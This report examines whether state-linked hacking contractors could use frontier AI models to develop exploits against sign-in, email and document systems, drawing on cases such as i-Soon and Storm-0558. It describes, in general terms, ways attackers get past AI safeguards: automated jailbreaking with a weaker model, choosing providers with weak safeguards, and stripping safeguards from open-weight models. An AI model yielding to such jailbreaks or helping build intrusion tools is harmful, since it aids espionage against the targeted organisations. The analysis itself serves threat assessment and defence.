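# AI-assisted exploit development by state-linked hacking contractors

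## What the feared misuse consists of

State-linked hacking contractors are private companies and freelance teams that break into computer systems for a government, or sell it access, tools or stolen data. They form a documented industry, and they hacked successfully long before AI models could help them. The fear is that they will now use frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to build exploits, which are code or procedures that turn a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. They would target the sign-in, email and document software that nearly every large organisation runs. Thousands of organisations use the same few products, so one working exploit could give access to many networks.

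In a simple version of the scenario, a company of twenty people holds a contract with a regional office of an intelligence service. The office wants the correspondence of several foreign ministries and of the manufacturers that supply their armies. These organisations all use the same email server software or the same sign-in service. The team obtains a frontier model, gets around its developer's safeguards, and uses it to search that software for a flaw. Once it has a working exploit, the team breaks into one ministry's email server, moves from there to the service that controls all the ministry's accounts, and copies what the customer asked for. It repeats this with other targets until the software's maker issues a fix and the remaining targets install it.

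Five things have to go right for the contractor:

1. It gains use of a capable model.
2. It gets past the model's safeguards.
3. It finds an unknown flaw, or turns a known one into a working exploit.
4. It turns that exploit into network-wide access, meaning control that reaches most of an organisation's accounts or machines.
5. It uses the access before someone closes it.

The chance that the whole operation succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance (an invented figure), the product would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Lowering just one step to 10% would reduce the product to about 4%. Contractors can try again, and ten independent attempts at 33% would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a safeguard that stops one trick will probably stop similar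 ones, so the actual chance of at least one success would be lower than 98%.

### Getting a model, and getting past its safeguards

Most models are sold openly, and using one can require only an account. Attackers who want to hide behind someone else steal access instead. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a trade in stolen keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. A thief can resell a stolen key or use it at the victim's expense, and the traffic looks like the victim's own.

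Models that developers hold back are harder to reach. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says all of those ways failed. Anthropic restricts its Mythos-class models because of their hacking ability, and the only misuse of them it found was one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects on its own service.

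Safeguards are the layers of measures a developer uses to prevent misuse, ranging from refusal training to account monitoring. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Attackers can get plenty of useful help without one, because defenders also make some of the same requests, such as asking a model to read code for flaws. Microsoft (2026) observed attackers both jailbreaking models and abusing their intended capabilities.

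Where safeguards do stand in the way, a contractor has three routes past them.

The team can use a model it controls to propose and refine jailbreaks against a stronger one, keeping whatever works. This replaces patient human labour with computing time. It is the most worrying route because it can give the team the help of the most capable and best-protected model. However, the attempts run on the servers of the stronger model's developer, who can see a long run of failures and close the team's accounts.

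Developers differ widely in what they block, so attackers can choose the provider with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a well-known jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models used for comparison. The paper argues for tighter export controls on Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the model dates from 2025, but attackers' later behaviour is consistent with the result. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports on Chinese-speaking attackers whom the security company Palo Alto Networks tracked through 25 operations. They used models from Zhipu and DeepSeek, claimed that the work was authorised, and met no refusals. When a lighter DeepSeek model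 failed against a target, they switched to a heavier one.

The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes its parameters, so anyone can download them, run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Running it this way requires no account, so no one can stop misuse by closing one. The attacker gets a weaker model, though estimates of how much weaker vary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimates that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), trails leading US systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Microsoft puts the lag at seven months for orchestrating attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Defenders use these models too. Metz, in *A hacking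 competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*, describes a security company that used Z.AI's models to win a three-month contest in finding flaws in live networks.

If other models continue to trail the best one by months, one developer's safeguards can keep a contractor from using the best model for a while, but they cannot prevent it from getting any AI help. How much the delay matters depends on how capable a model the contractor needs for its next step.

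### Finding a flaw and making it work

A zero-day is a flaw with no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. An N-day is a publicly known flaw, usually with a fix available. Zero-days work against every user of a product, but each use risks exposing the flaw. N-days cost much less to obtain, but they work only during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on users' systems. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the code before and after the fix.

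AI systems already do both kinds of work outside the laboratory. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's analysts found an agent framework on a server. Such software lets a model use tools, keep records and work through many steps without a person directing each one. This one compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it with no person involved. Anthropic found Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who kept Claude searching the software of network appliances for zero-days around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AI agents exploited a zero-day in a medical imaging application after a day of failed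 break-in attempts.

None of these targets was a sign-in or email system, so the cases support the general ability but don't settle whether it extends to the scenario's particular targets. The word "possible" also needs care, because a claimed exploit may not work. Help Net Security notes that after fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP appeared in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work circulated online. Models produce convincing descriptions of flaws far more easily than reliable attacks, and a contractor needs working attacks because its customers pay for access.

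### Why the sign-in service matters most

An identity system controls who may sign in to what; Microsoft's Active Directory and Entra ID are common examples. Productivity systems are shared email, document and collaboration software such as Exchange, SharePoint and Microsoft 365. In many organisations, these applications accept a token, a short statement signed by the identity system that a person has signed in, and verify the signature rather than checking a password themselves. An attacker who steals the signing key can therefore issue valid tokens in other people's names, and one who becomes an administrator of the identity system can create accounts, reset passwords and grant permissions. Either attacker can then open the applications that rely on the identity system without a further exploit.

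Control of email gives a lesser version of the same power, because password-reset messages arrive there. Email also contains much of what a spy wants to read.

A 2026 intrusion shows how this kind of attack works, though AI had no reported role in it. Network Security Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit Critical VMware vCenter Zero-Day to Gain Admin Access* describes how a suspected Chinese espionage group used a zero-day in vCenter, which manages an organisation's virtual machines, to take over vCenter's token service. Installing the fix does not remove an intruder who has done this. The victim must also replace the signing keys and administrator passwords, because vCenter would still accept tokens made with the old keys.

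In the cloud, each organisation has a tenant, its own separate area within a shared service. Organisations give outside suppliers' applications access to their tenants to make backups or manage accounts. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, abused such applications belonging to the IT supplier ConnectWise. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group tried to enter more than 2,250 tenants and that the security company Huntress counted more than 300 where a sign-in succeeded. In one tenant, an application assigned itself the top administrator role.

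Storm-0940 used ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for penetration testing (attacking a system, normally with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses). It had stolen the applications' credentials, so it reached the fourth step of the scenario without exploiting any flaw in the sign-in system or in Microsoft's products. How it stole them remains unclear.

### Using the access in time

Access ends when the victim installs a fix, notices the intruder or replaces the stolen credentials, so contractors plant a second way in. The intruders at ConnectWise's customers added new credentials set to last until 2028. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports Microsoft's caution that the sign-ins do not necessarily mean that anyone viewed or took customer data. It also reports that the Chinese embassy rejected the accusation.

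Speed helps here, and some of Storm-0940's attacks reached privileged access in under three hours. But *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that AI agent frameworks "trade stealth for speed", because they generate heavy traffic and touch almost everything they find. This suits a criminal who wants to steal a database and leave better than a contractor whose customer wants to read a ministry's mail for a year. The centre expects that someone may build quieter frameworks, which would reduce this disadvantage.

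### What AI adds

Uplift is the extra speed, scale or harm an attacker achieves with AI, compared with the same attacker without it. The comparison matters more for contractors than for amateurs, because an experienced team might have broken into a ministry anyway. In that case, the uplift is the month it saved or the additional ministries it had time to attack, whereas a novice who breaks in with a model's help owes nearly all of the result to the model. Counting every AI-assisted intrusion as harm caused by AI would therefore badly overstate the effect.

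So far, the field evidence suggests that AI mainly increases the volume of attacks. Palo Alto Networks believes that one operator or a small team ran all 25 of the operations it followed, against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or took data at 10. Its analysts concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity, Help Net Security reports. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) likewise describes state-backed groups using the tool to speed up work they already did. A large number of attempts can still achieve very little. Storm-0940's automated password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins at eight organisations and, according to Tom's Hardware, no successful ones.

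The most feared outcome is an exploit that the team could not have built without AI, which would be a much greater uplift. Anthropic argues that this focus is too narrow because AI has a larger effect across the whole intrusion, where it lets attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer people. One of its cases supports this view. A Russian espionage group used AI to run a phishing campaign that abused legitimate sign-in procedures, and took mail from at least eight organisations. Better-protected code would not have stopped the campaign. An estimate of the danger from AI-built exploits therefore covers only part of what a contractor can do with a model.

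### What would count as evidence

| Step | Evidence that would bear on it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain use of a model | Accounts, payments or stolen keys that lead back to a contractor | AI developers, cloud companies, prosecutors |
| Get past safeguards | Jailbreak success rates with every layer of protection switched on; refusal rates of open-weight models | Developers and outside testers |
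| Find or weaponise a flaw | An exploit that works against the real product as customers run it, with a record of the model's share in the work | Capability testers, software makers |
| Gain network-wide access | Takeover of a realistic simulated network with defenders present; forensic records of real intrusions | Test laboratories, incident responders |
| Use it in time | Time to detection, speed of patching, proof that data left | Victims, security companies |

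Measuring uplift also requires comparing people of similar skill working with and without a model. Nobody can run that experiment on a working contractor, so researchers have to infer uplift from substitutes and from changes in a group's pace over time.

Each source of evidence covers only part of a contractor's work. An AI developer can read requests to its own model, but it cannot see what the team does with an exploit on another machine, or anything done by a team that runs an open-weight model privately. Incident responders start with the victim's systems and often cannot tell which model the attackers used, because a framework such as ARTEX works with any model. Google's analysts could connect one framework to several frontier and local models because its operators had left a server exposed. Laboratory tests measure ability under chosen conditions, but they don't show whether a contractor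 has a customer for the work. Court files and leaked company records do reveal customers and prices, but often years after the events.

Field evidence also over-represents careless attackers. A patient team with its own hardware and methods that are hard to detect could be missing from all of these records, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that the scenario has not happened.

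## What leaks, indictments and sanctions show about hacking contractors

The best-documented hacking contractor is i-Soon, a Chinese company also known as Anxun. On 16 February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of its internal files on the public code-hosting site GitHub, according to The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China's commercial hacking industry*. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, counted over 570 files, images and chat messages, including contract books, staff lists, target lists and what appear to be screenshots of stolen data. The files are probably genuine. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how the files leaked, and the security company HarfangLab points out that the employees did not question the files' authenticity.

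In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees, two Chinese police officers and two freelancers. The prosecutors' account of how the business worked agrees with the leak, but it is not fully independent evidence because they had a year to read the leaked files. The US charges described below are allegations unless a conviction is mentioned.

### Who orders the work, and what it costs

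i-Soon's main customers were the Ministry of State Security, which is China's civilian intelligence service, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. As the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) sets out, the company worked in two ways. Sometimes an officer asked for a particular victim. At other times i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer, and it sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. It also sold hacking methods and taught police officers to hack without its help.

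i-Soon charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Prosecutors put its total revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. At those prices, $10 million in sales from inboxes alone would have meant between about 133 and 1,000 inboxes. Its targets included the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia, as well as news organisations, religious groups and the New York State Assembly. A contractor that sells access by the inbox has an obvious reason to want an exploit against a whole email server, which could open hundreds of inboxes at once, even if its customer wants only a few of them.

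Despite these prices, leaked records show that i-Soon made thin profits, paid its staff poorly and kept losing them. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes a long chat in which the founders repeatedly discussed weak sales and the need for more staff and government contracts. Most of the staff had vocational-school degrees. One employee complained about dealing with public-sector customers and hoped for work that did not come from the police.

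i-Soon's technology was also fairly ordinary. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the files contain no sign of unique or especially powerful tools. R Street Institute's *What to Think About the I-Soon Chinese Hacker Contractor Leak* describes the documents as evidence of a competitive market, in which a company had to offer better service, supply useful intelligence or pursue a wide range of possible customers. i-Soon offered its data to dozens of bureaus and cultivated connections. Its executives discussed joining a government anti-poverty scheme to meet the right officials.

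### Freelancers, brokers and officers

The two freelancers charged in March 2025, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, worked without a large company. According to the US Department of Justice, they and their partners broke into US technology companies, law firms, defence contractors, universities and local governments between 2013 and 2024, and sold the stolen data to various customers, only some of whom had links to the Chinese state. Zhou acted as a broker and sold some of Yin's stolen data through i-Soon. The US sanctioned Zhou and his company, Shanghai Heiying, on the day of the charges. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* describes him as a data broker who dealt in data from critical infrastructure networks.

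Prosecutors also tie Yin to the break-in at the Treasury in late 2024. According to a news report reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (2025), it affected more than 400 computers and 3,000 files. The report also describes messages in which Yin told a colleague that he preferred American targets and hoped one big break-in would pay for a car. Fortune (2025) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington suggested the charges were a smear and asked for evidence rather than speculation.

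Hackers who choose their own targets do more damage than serving the customer requires. They attack whatever is vulnerable and then look for something to sell, which means many victims have nothing that any intelligence service wanted. The hackers may also leave those systems open to other attackers.

Other contractors work under much closer direction. Xu Zewei allegedly hacked for the Shanghai branch of the Ministry of State Security while working at Shanghai Powerock Network. According to the US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu told an officer on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Three days later the officer told him to open the mailboxes of specific COVID-19 researchers, and Xu later confirmed that he had the contents.

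From late 2020, Xu and his partner Zhang Yu allegedly took part in the mass intrusions through Microsoft Exchange. Xu reported one successful intrusion on 30 January 2021, over a month before Microsoft disclosed the campaign. A contractor therefore appears to have been using flaws in a major email product before Microsoft had released a fix. Prosecutors do not explain who found the flaws or how Xu got them. In late February, an officer directed him to collect a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. This suggests that the ministry was coordinating several hackers and pooling what they obtained. If so, a small contractor may get much of its power from the agency that hires it.

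Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him to the United States on 25 April 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*. He faces nine counts, while Zhang remains at large. The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US* reports that Xu has repeatedly denied involvement and that China's foreign ministry criticised Italy's decision.

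### Where the exploits come from

Contractors often don't need new exploits. Salt Typhoon is the industry's name for a set of intrusions into telephone and internet companies around the world since at least 2021. In August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries linked the activity to three Chinese companies: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. According to the agencies' joint advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, 2025), the companies supply products and services to China's intelligence services, including units of the army and the Ministry of State Security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes them as part of a wider trade that includes security firms, data brokers and hackers for hire (NCSC, 2025).

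The agencies found that the Salt Typhoon hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, and had not seen them use any zero-days. One of the flaws dates from 2018, so some victims had left it open for years. The agencies also said they lacked critical information about how the hackers got in, so they could have missed a zero-day. Even so, the hackers stole call records and customer data of great value to spies largely through known flaws.

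The advisory doesn't make clear how the three companies divided the work. A company that supplies equipment or software to an intelligence service might never access a victim's network. Of the three, the US government has accused only Sichuan Juxinhe of direct involvement in Salt Typhoon. The Treasury sanctioned it on those grounds in January 2025, Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025) reports.

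Some contractors find zero-days themselves. Guan Tianfeng was a security researcher at Sichuan Silence, a company in Chengdu, who entered hacking contests on its behalf and posted newly found exploits in online forums. The US Department of Justice's *China-Based Hacker Charged for Conspiring to Develop and Deploy Malware* alleges that in 2020 he found an unknown flaw in firewalls made by the British company Sophos, and that he and his colleagues used it to infect about 81,000 of them. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Cybersecurity Company Involved in Compromise of Firewall Products* (2024) dates the attack to 22–25 April and counts more than 23,000 infected firewalls in the United States, 36 of which protected critical infrastructure companies.

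The malware stole usernames and passwords. Sophos discovered the attack and repaired its customers' firewalls in about two days. The attackers then changed their malware to encrypt the computers of anyone who tried to remove it, but this failed. The US Treasury describes Chinese intelligence services as Sichuan Silence's core clients, yet neither US announcement names an agency that ordered this attack. The attack could have been another speculative venture. Using the zero-day on so many devices at once exposed it almost immediately, which an espionage customer would normally want to avoid.

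#### China's rule on reporting flaws

A third possible source is the state. Since 1 September 2021, China's rules on software vulnerabilities have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also restrict publication before a fix is ready and forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Independent researchers may report to the ministry voluntarily. Makers can rarely write, test and distribute a fix in two days, so the ministry will often know about flaws that are still unpatched.

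Whether these reports reach government hackers is disputed. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the industry ministry shares them with the national computer emergency response team, whose partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft judged in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rules had probably led China-based groups to use more zero-days. The Chinese government says the rules are meant to get flaws fixed.

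The evidence for a pipeline is strong on access to reported flaws but weaker on their use in attacks. Neither publication traces a particular flaw from a report to the ministry to its use in an intrusion. Chinese groups could also have used more zero-days because they hired better researchers, or defenders could have caught more of them. The clearest known example of a flaw passing from Chinese researchers to attackers predates the rules. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* reported that attackers had used an iPhone exploit, first shown at a Chinese hacking contest in 2018, against Uyghurs before Apple fixed it.

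The Hacker News (2024) reports that Sophos twice received a report of a serious flaw from researchers in China around the time that attackers used the same flaw. In 2020, the attacks began one day after the report. The second report came in March 2022, six months after the rules took effect, and Sophos does not know who sent it. Someone may have leaked or shared these flaws, or sold them twice, or two teams may have found the same flaw independently, which happens fairly often when many people study one product.

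#### Brokers and insiders

Exploits are also for sale. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) describes Operation Zero, a Russian broker that claims to buy exploits from developers and resell them to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. One of its suppliers was Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. He later became general manager of Trenchant, a part of the US defence company L3Harris that develops hacking tools for Western governments.

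Ovr three years, Williams stole at least eight exploit components that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, whereas most of the other cases still involve untested charges. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The Treasury sanctioned the broker's network the same week, Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026) reports.

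Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer an estimated $35 million, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets*. ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026) reports that it is unclear which tools he sold, so people outside the investigation can't tell whether any of them worked against sign-in or email systems.

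If the $1.3 million is roughly what Williams received, he got about $160,000 per component, before any markup by the broker. To buy one component at that price, i-Soon would have had to sell three inboxes at its highest price or about sixteen at its lowest. The best exploits cost far more. *Former L3Harris Trenchant boss jailed for selling hacking tools to Russian broker* reports that Operation Zero offers millions of dollars for flaws in iPhones, Android phones and messaging apps. A company with thin profits would struggle to pay that much unless a customer paid in advance.

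### Russia and Iran

Governments elsewhere also hire private companies, though they divide the work differently. In March 2023, news organisations including *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post* published the Vulkan files, more than 5,000 pages from a Moscow company called NTC Vulkan. An insider who opposed the invasion of Ukraine had passed them to a German reporter. The documents, dated between 2016 and 2021, connect the company to Russia's military, domestic and foreign intelligence services.

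Vulkan built software for customers who did the hacking themselves. One of its systems, Scan-V, was designed to search the internet for vulnerable machines and store the results for later operations. Others were designed to control internet traffic in a region and to train people to attack railways and similar infrastructure. The reporters could not establish whether anyone had used these systems in a real attack. Because Vulkan's engineers supplied tools rather than carrying out attacks, they could have added a great deal to Russia's capacity without leaving traces in a victim's logs.

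The Iranian example involves much simpler methods and no exploits. In March 2018 US prosecutors charged nine Iranians connected with the Mabna Institute, a company that allegedly hacked for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The hackers sent professors convincing emails that linked to copies of their universities' sign-in pages, and collected the passwords that people typed in. They targeted over 100,000 accounts and got into about 8,000, at 144 American universities and 176 in other countries. They also sold stolen research and library access to customers inside Iran.

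### Why some contractors appear in the records and others do not

Investigators and leakers did not choose these cases to represent the industry. The i-Soon leak shows one company, where somebody was angry or careless enough to let files out, and R Street Institute notes that nobody knows how much of the company's business those files cover. Successful firms with contented employees and good security should leak less often. Those firms might also have better exploits and higher profits than i-Soon, so i-Soon's ordinary tools are poor evidence about the top firms.

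Prosecutions have a different bias. American prosecutors pursue people who attack American victims, and they publish the facts that support a charge. Most of the accused are in China and will never answer the charges in court. FDD's *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026) describes Xu's extradition to Houston as an exception, which happened only because he travelled to a country that would arrest him.

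The age of these cases is the more serious problem for judging the effect of AI. Sichuan Silence attacked Sophos in 2020, the charges against Xu cover alleged conduct up to 2021, and those against i-Soon's employees cover alleged conduct up to 2023. Even Yin's latest alleged break-ins were in 2024, before AI agents could carry out much of an intrusion. None of the US announcements of charges against these Chinese hackers mentions AI. The cases are most useful as a baseline, because they show what contractors could do without AI and what they found difficult.

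### What holds contractors back, and what AI could change

Of the limits on these contractors, AI seems most likely to ease the shortage of skilled labour. i-Soon relied on poorly paid staff with vocational degrees and kept losing people, whereas Sichuan Silence's attack depended on a researcher who could find a zero-day. A model that reads code, explains an unfamiliar product and corrects a failed exploit would help i-Soon more than Sichuan Silence. Experts would still have to recognise when the model is wrong and when an action will alert the victim, but each expert could supervise more work.

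AI could also make exploits cheaper. A contractor that cannot afford a broker's prices might instead pay for computing time and search for flaws itself, much as the Changsha operators did with Claude. Zero-days found this way would matter most against organisations that install fixes promptly. An extra zero-day adds little against victims like Salt Typhoon's, which had left known flaws unpatched, and attackers would gain more there from exploiting published flaws faster.

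The Sophos case shows another kind of labour shortage. A handful of people infected 81,000 firewalls in a few days and could not have explored the networks behind them by hand before Sophos responded. An agent framework could have tried the stolen passwords, ranked the victims by value and moved further into the most valuable networks while the flaw was still open. For a team that already has a good exploit, this may be more useful than help with writing one.

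The effect on profits is harder to predict. Cheaper break-ins would lower every contractor's costs, but with this much competition, most of the saving would probably go to customers through lower prices. A police bureau could buy more inboxes with the same budget. But i-Soon's founders worried about finding buyers, and hackers who steal data before finding a buyer already take a lot that the government does not want. Cheaper hacking does not help a company whose main difficulty is sales. AI might help such a company by translating and searching stolen email, which would make unread messages easier to sell. i-Soon already offered email analysis as a service.

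Lower costs could also bring in new competitors. Yin and Zhou operated for years with a broker and rented servers, and a model that did the work of several technicians would make such a partnership more productive. They would still need a buyer, though, and some of Zhou's sales went through i-Soon, which already had the contracts with the ministries. AI offers little help with selling, because an officer who orders the mailboxes of particular researchers has to trust the contractor to deliver them and keep quiet. Companies have built that trust through personal connections and earlier jobs.

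## What past intrusions through sign-in, email and document systems show about severity

i-Soon sold email inboxes one at a time. Since 2021, several groups of attackers have gained the means to open thousands, by breaking into the servers that store the mail or by forging the proof of identity that those servers accept. Like the contractor cases, the best-documented of these intrusions predate capable AI agents. They are still a guide to severity, because the harm depends on what attackers reach and what they do there, whether or not a model helped them get in.

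### How one flaw reaches many accounts

An identity system signs tokens that each list the holder, the holder's organisation, the application the token is for and when it expires. Applications check the signature with a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. A well-written application also checks that the key is allowed to sign tokens for that type of account, that the token is for the right tenant and application, and that it is still valid.

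An attacker who steals the signing key can forge passes. An attacker without the key can still use a pass where it should not work, such as in another company's tenant, if an application skips one of the checks. Strong passwords and second factors, such as a code on a phone, do not stop a forged pass, because the attacker skips the step at which the identity system asks for them. An attacker with an administrator's account does not need to forge passes, because the identity system will issue real ones.

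An Exchange or SharePoint server on an organisation's own premises is part of the internal network and often has broad permissions there. An attacker who can run code on it may find an administrator's credentials, use them on the next machine, and continue until they control Active Directory and nearly every account. In the cloud, all tenants share one sign-in service, so a stolen key or a missing check can expose many organisations at once.

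### Servers that customers run themselves

In January 2021 the security company Volexity noticed large amounts of data leaving two customers' Exchange servers. The attackers were using flaws that Microsoft did not fix until 2 March, about two months after the first known attacks. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state group it calls Hafnium, and US prosecutors allege that the contractor Xu Zewei took part. Other groups began using the same flaws around the time the fixes came out. Krebs on Security reported within days that attackers had broken into at least 30,000 organisations in the United States, many of them small businesses and local governments.

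The attackers could copy the mail on a server, and they often left behind a web shell, a small hidden program that let them return. Installing the fix did not remove it. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete web shells from hundreds of American servers without asking the owners first.

The attacks on SharePoint in July 2025 followed a similar course in less time. The Dutch security company Eye Security raised the alarm on 18 July after an alert from a customer's server, and Microsoft released emergency fixes within days. Microsoft (2025) named two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, among the attackers. A third group based in China, Storm-2603, used the flaws to deploy ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. CyberScoop reports that Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant described the earliest attacks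 as broad and opportunistic and expected more groups with different motives to join in. GuruFocus' *Microsoft Rushes To Plug SharePoint Flaws After Wave Of Cyber Intrusions* repeats an early press count of around 100 organisations breached in one weekend, a rough figure that does not show what the attackers took.

SharePoint has remained a target. Attackers exploited one new flaw before Microsoft fixed it in April 2026, according to SecurityWeek. On 14 July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned of attacks through that flaw and two others, which affected every supported self-hosted version of SharePoint. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026) raised the count to five a week later. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026) added two more in August, and eSecurity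 Planet's *SharePoint CVE-2026-65660 Exploited as CISA Deadline Hits* (2026) reported another in September. Together they report at least eight exploited SharePoint flaws within about six months.

In some of these attacks, the intruders stole machine keys, which a SharePoint server uses to sign data that it later accepts as genuine. As in the vCenter intrusion, the owner must then replace the keys as well as install the fix. Many organisations have no routine for replacing keys, according to a security executive quoted in SC Media's *SharePoint vulnerability steals machine keys; fourth recent exploit*.

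The security company Rapid7 (2026) used publicly available AI models in early 2026 to help find two of the eight flaws, the pair that the Singaporean agency later warned about. A working exploit for one of them appeared online on 11 August, and someone was using it against decoy servers within about a day, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft SharePoint Server Multiple Vulnerabilities (Actively Exploited)*. Attackers thus benefited from AI-assisted research without needing a model of their own.

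Email software on users' computers is also exposed. Kovacs (2026), in *Exploited Outlook Zero-Day Among 1,094 Flaws Patched by Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft's November fixes covered an Outlook flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

### The stolen key of 2023

Customers of a cloud service don't have to patch its servers, but they can't inspect them either. In May and June 2023, the Chinese espionage group Storm-0558 read mail from 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety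 Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts.

Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys that year after an outage linked to its manual process for doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer mail, but Exchange Online also accepted it for business accounts because Microsoft had put its consumer and business keys on one shared list without making sure that applications told them apart. With the key and this flaw, the group could have opened essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

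The group opened very few of the email accounts that the key could access. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets selectively to lower the risk of discovery. The board thinks the group also prioritized urgent and valuable information, and several of the State Department accounts belonged to people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. The key could have opened other Microsoft cloud applications too, though Microsoft is confident that the group used it only on email.

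The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. It had paid for a premium licence that recorded each access to a mailbox, and its analysts had written their own alarm for unusual access, which went off in mid-June. Few if any other victims had those records. At the Commerce Department, Microsoft first dated the intrusion to 21 June, but later logs showed access from 6 June. Microsoft revoked the key in late June. Without the State Department's alarm, the group could probably have kept reading email for much longer.

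The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened". It blamed avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft, and noted that other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. It also criticised Microsoft's public statements. In September 2023 Microsoft had named a file left by a system crash as the probable source of the stolen key. Microsoft told the board in November that it had no evidence of the key in such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, when it still did not know how the group had got the key.

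An AI model might find a flaw like the missing check in Exchange Online, but that flaw would have been of little use to Storm-0558 without the stolen key. Microsoft suspects the theft was linked to a 2021 intrusion in which the group entered its corporate network through the compromised laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. It has no direct evidence for the link, so nobody outside the group knows whether stealing the key took an exploit, which matters when judging what AI could add.

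### A guessed password at Microsoft

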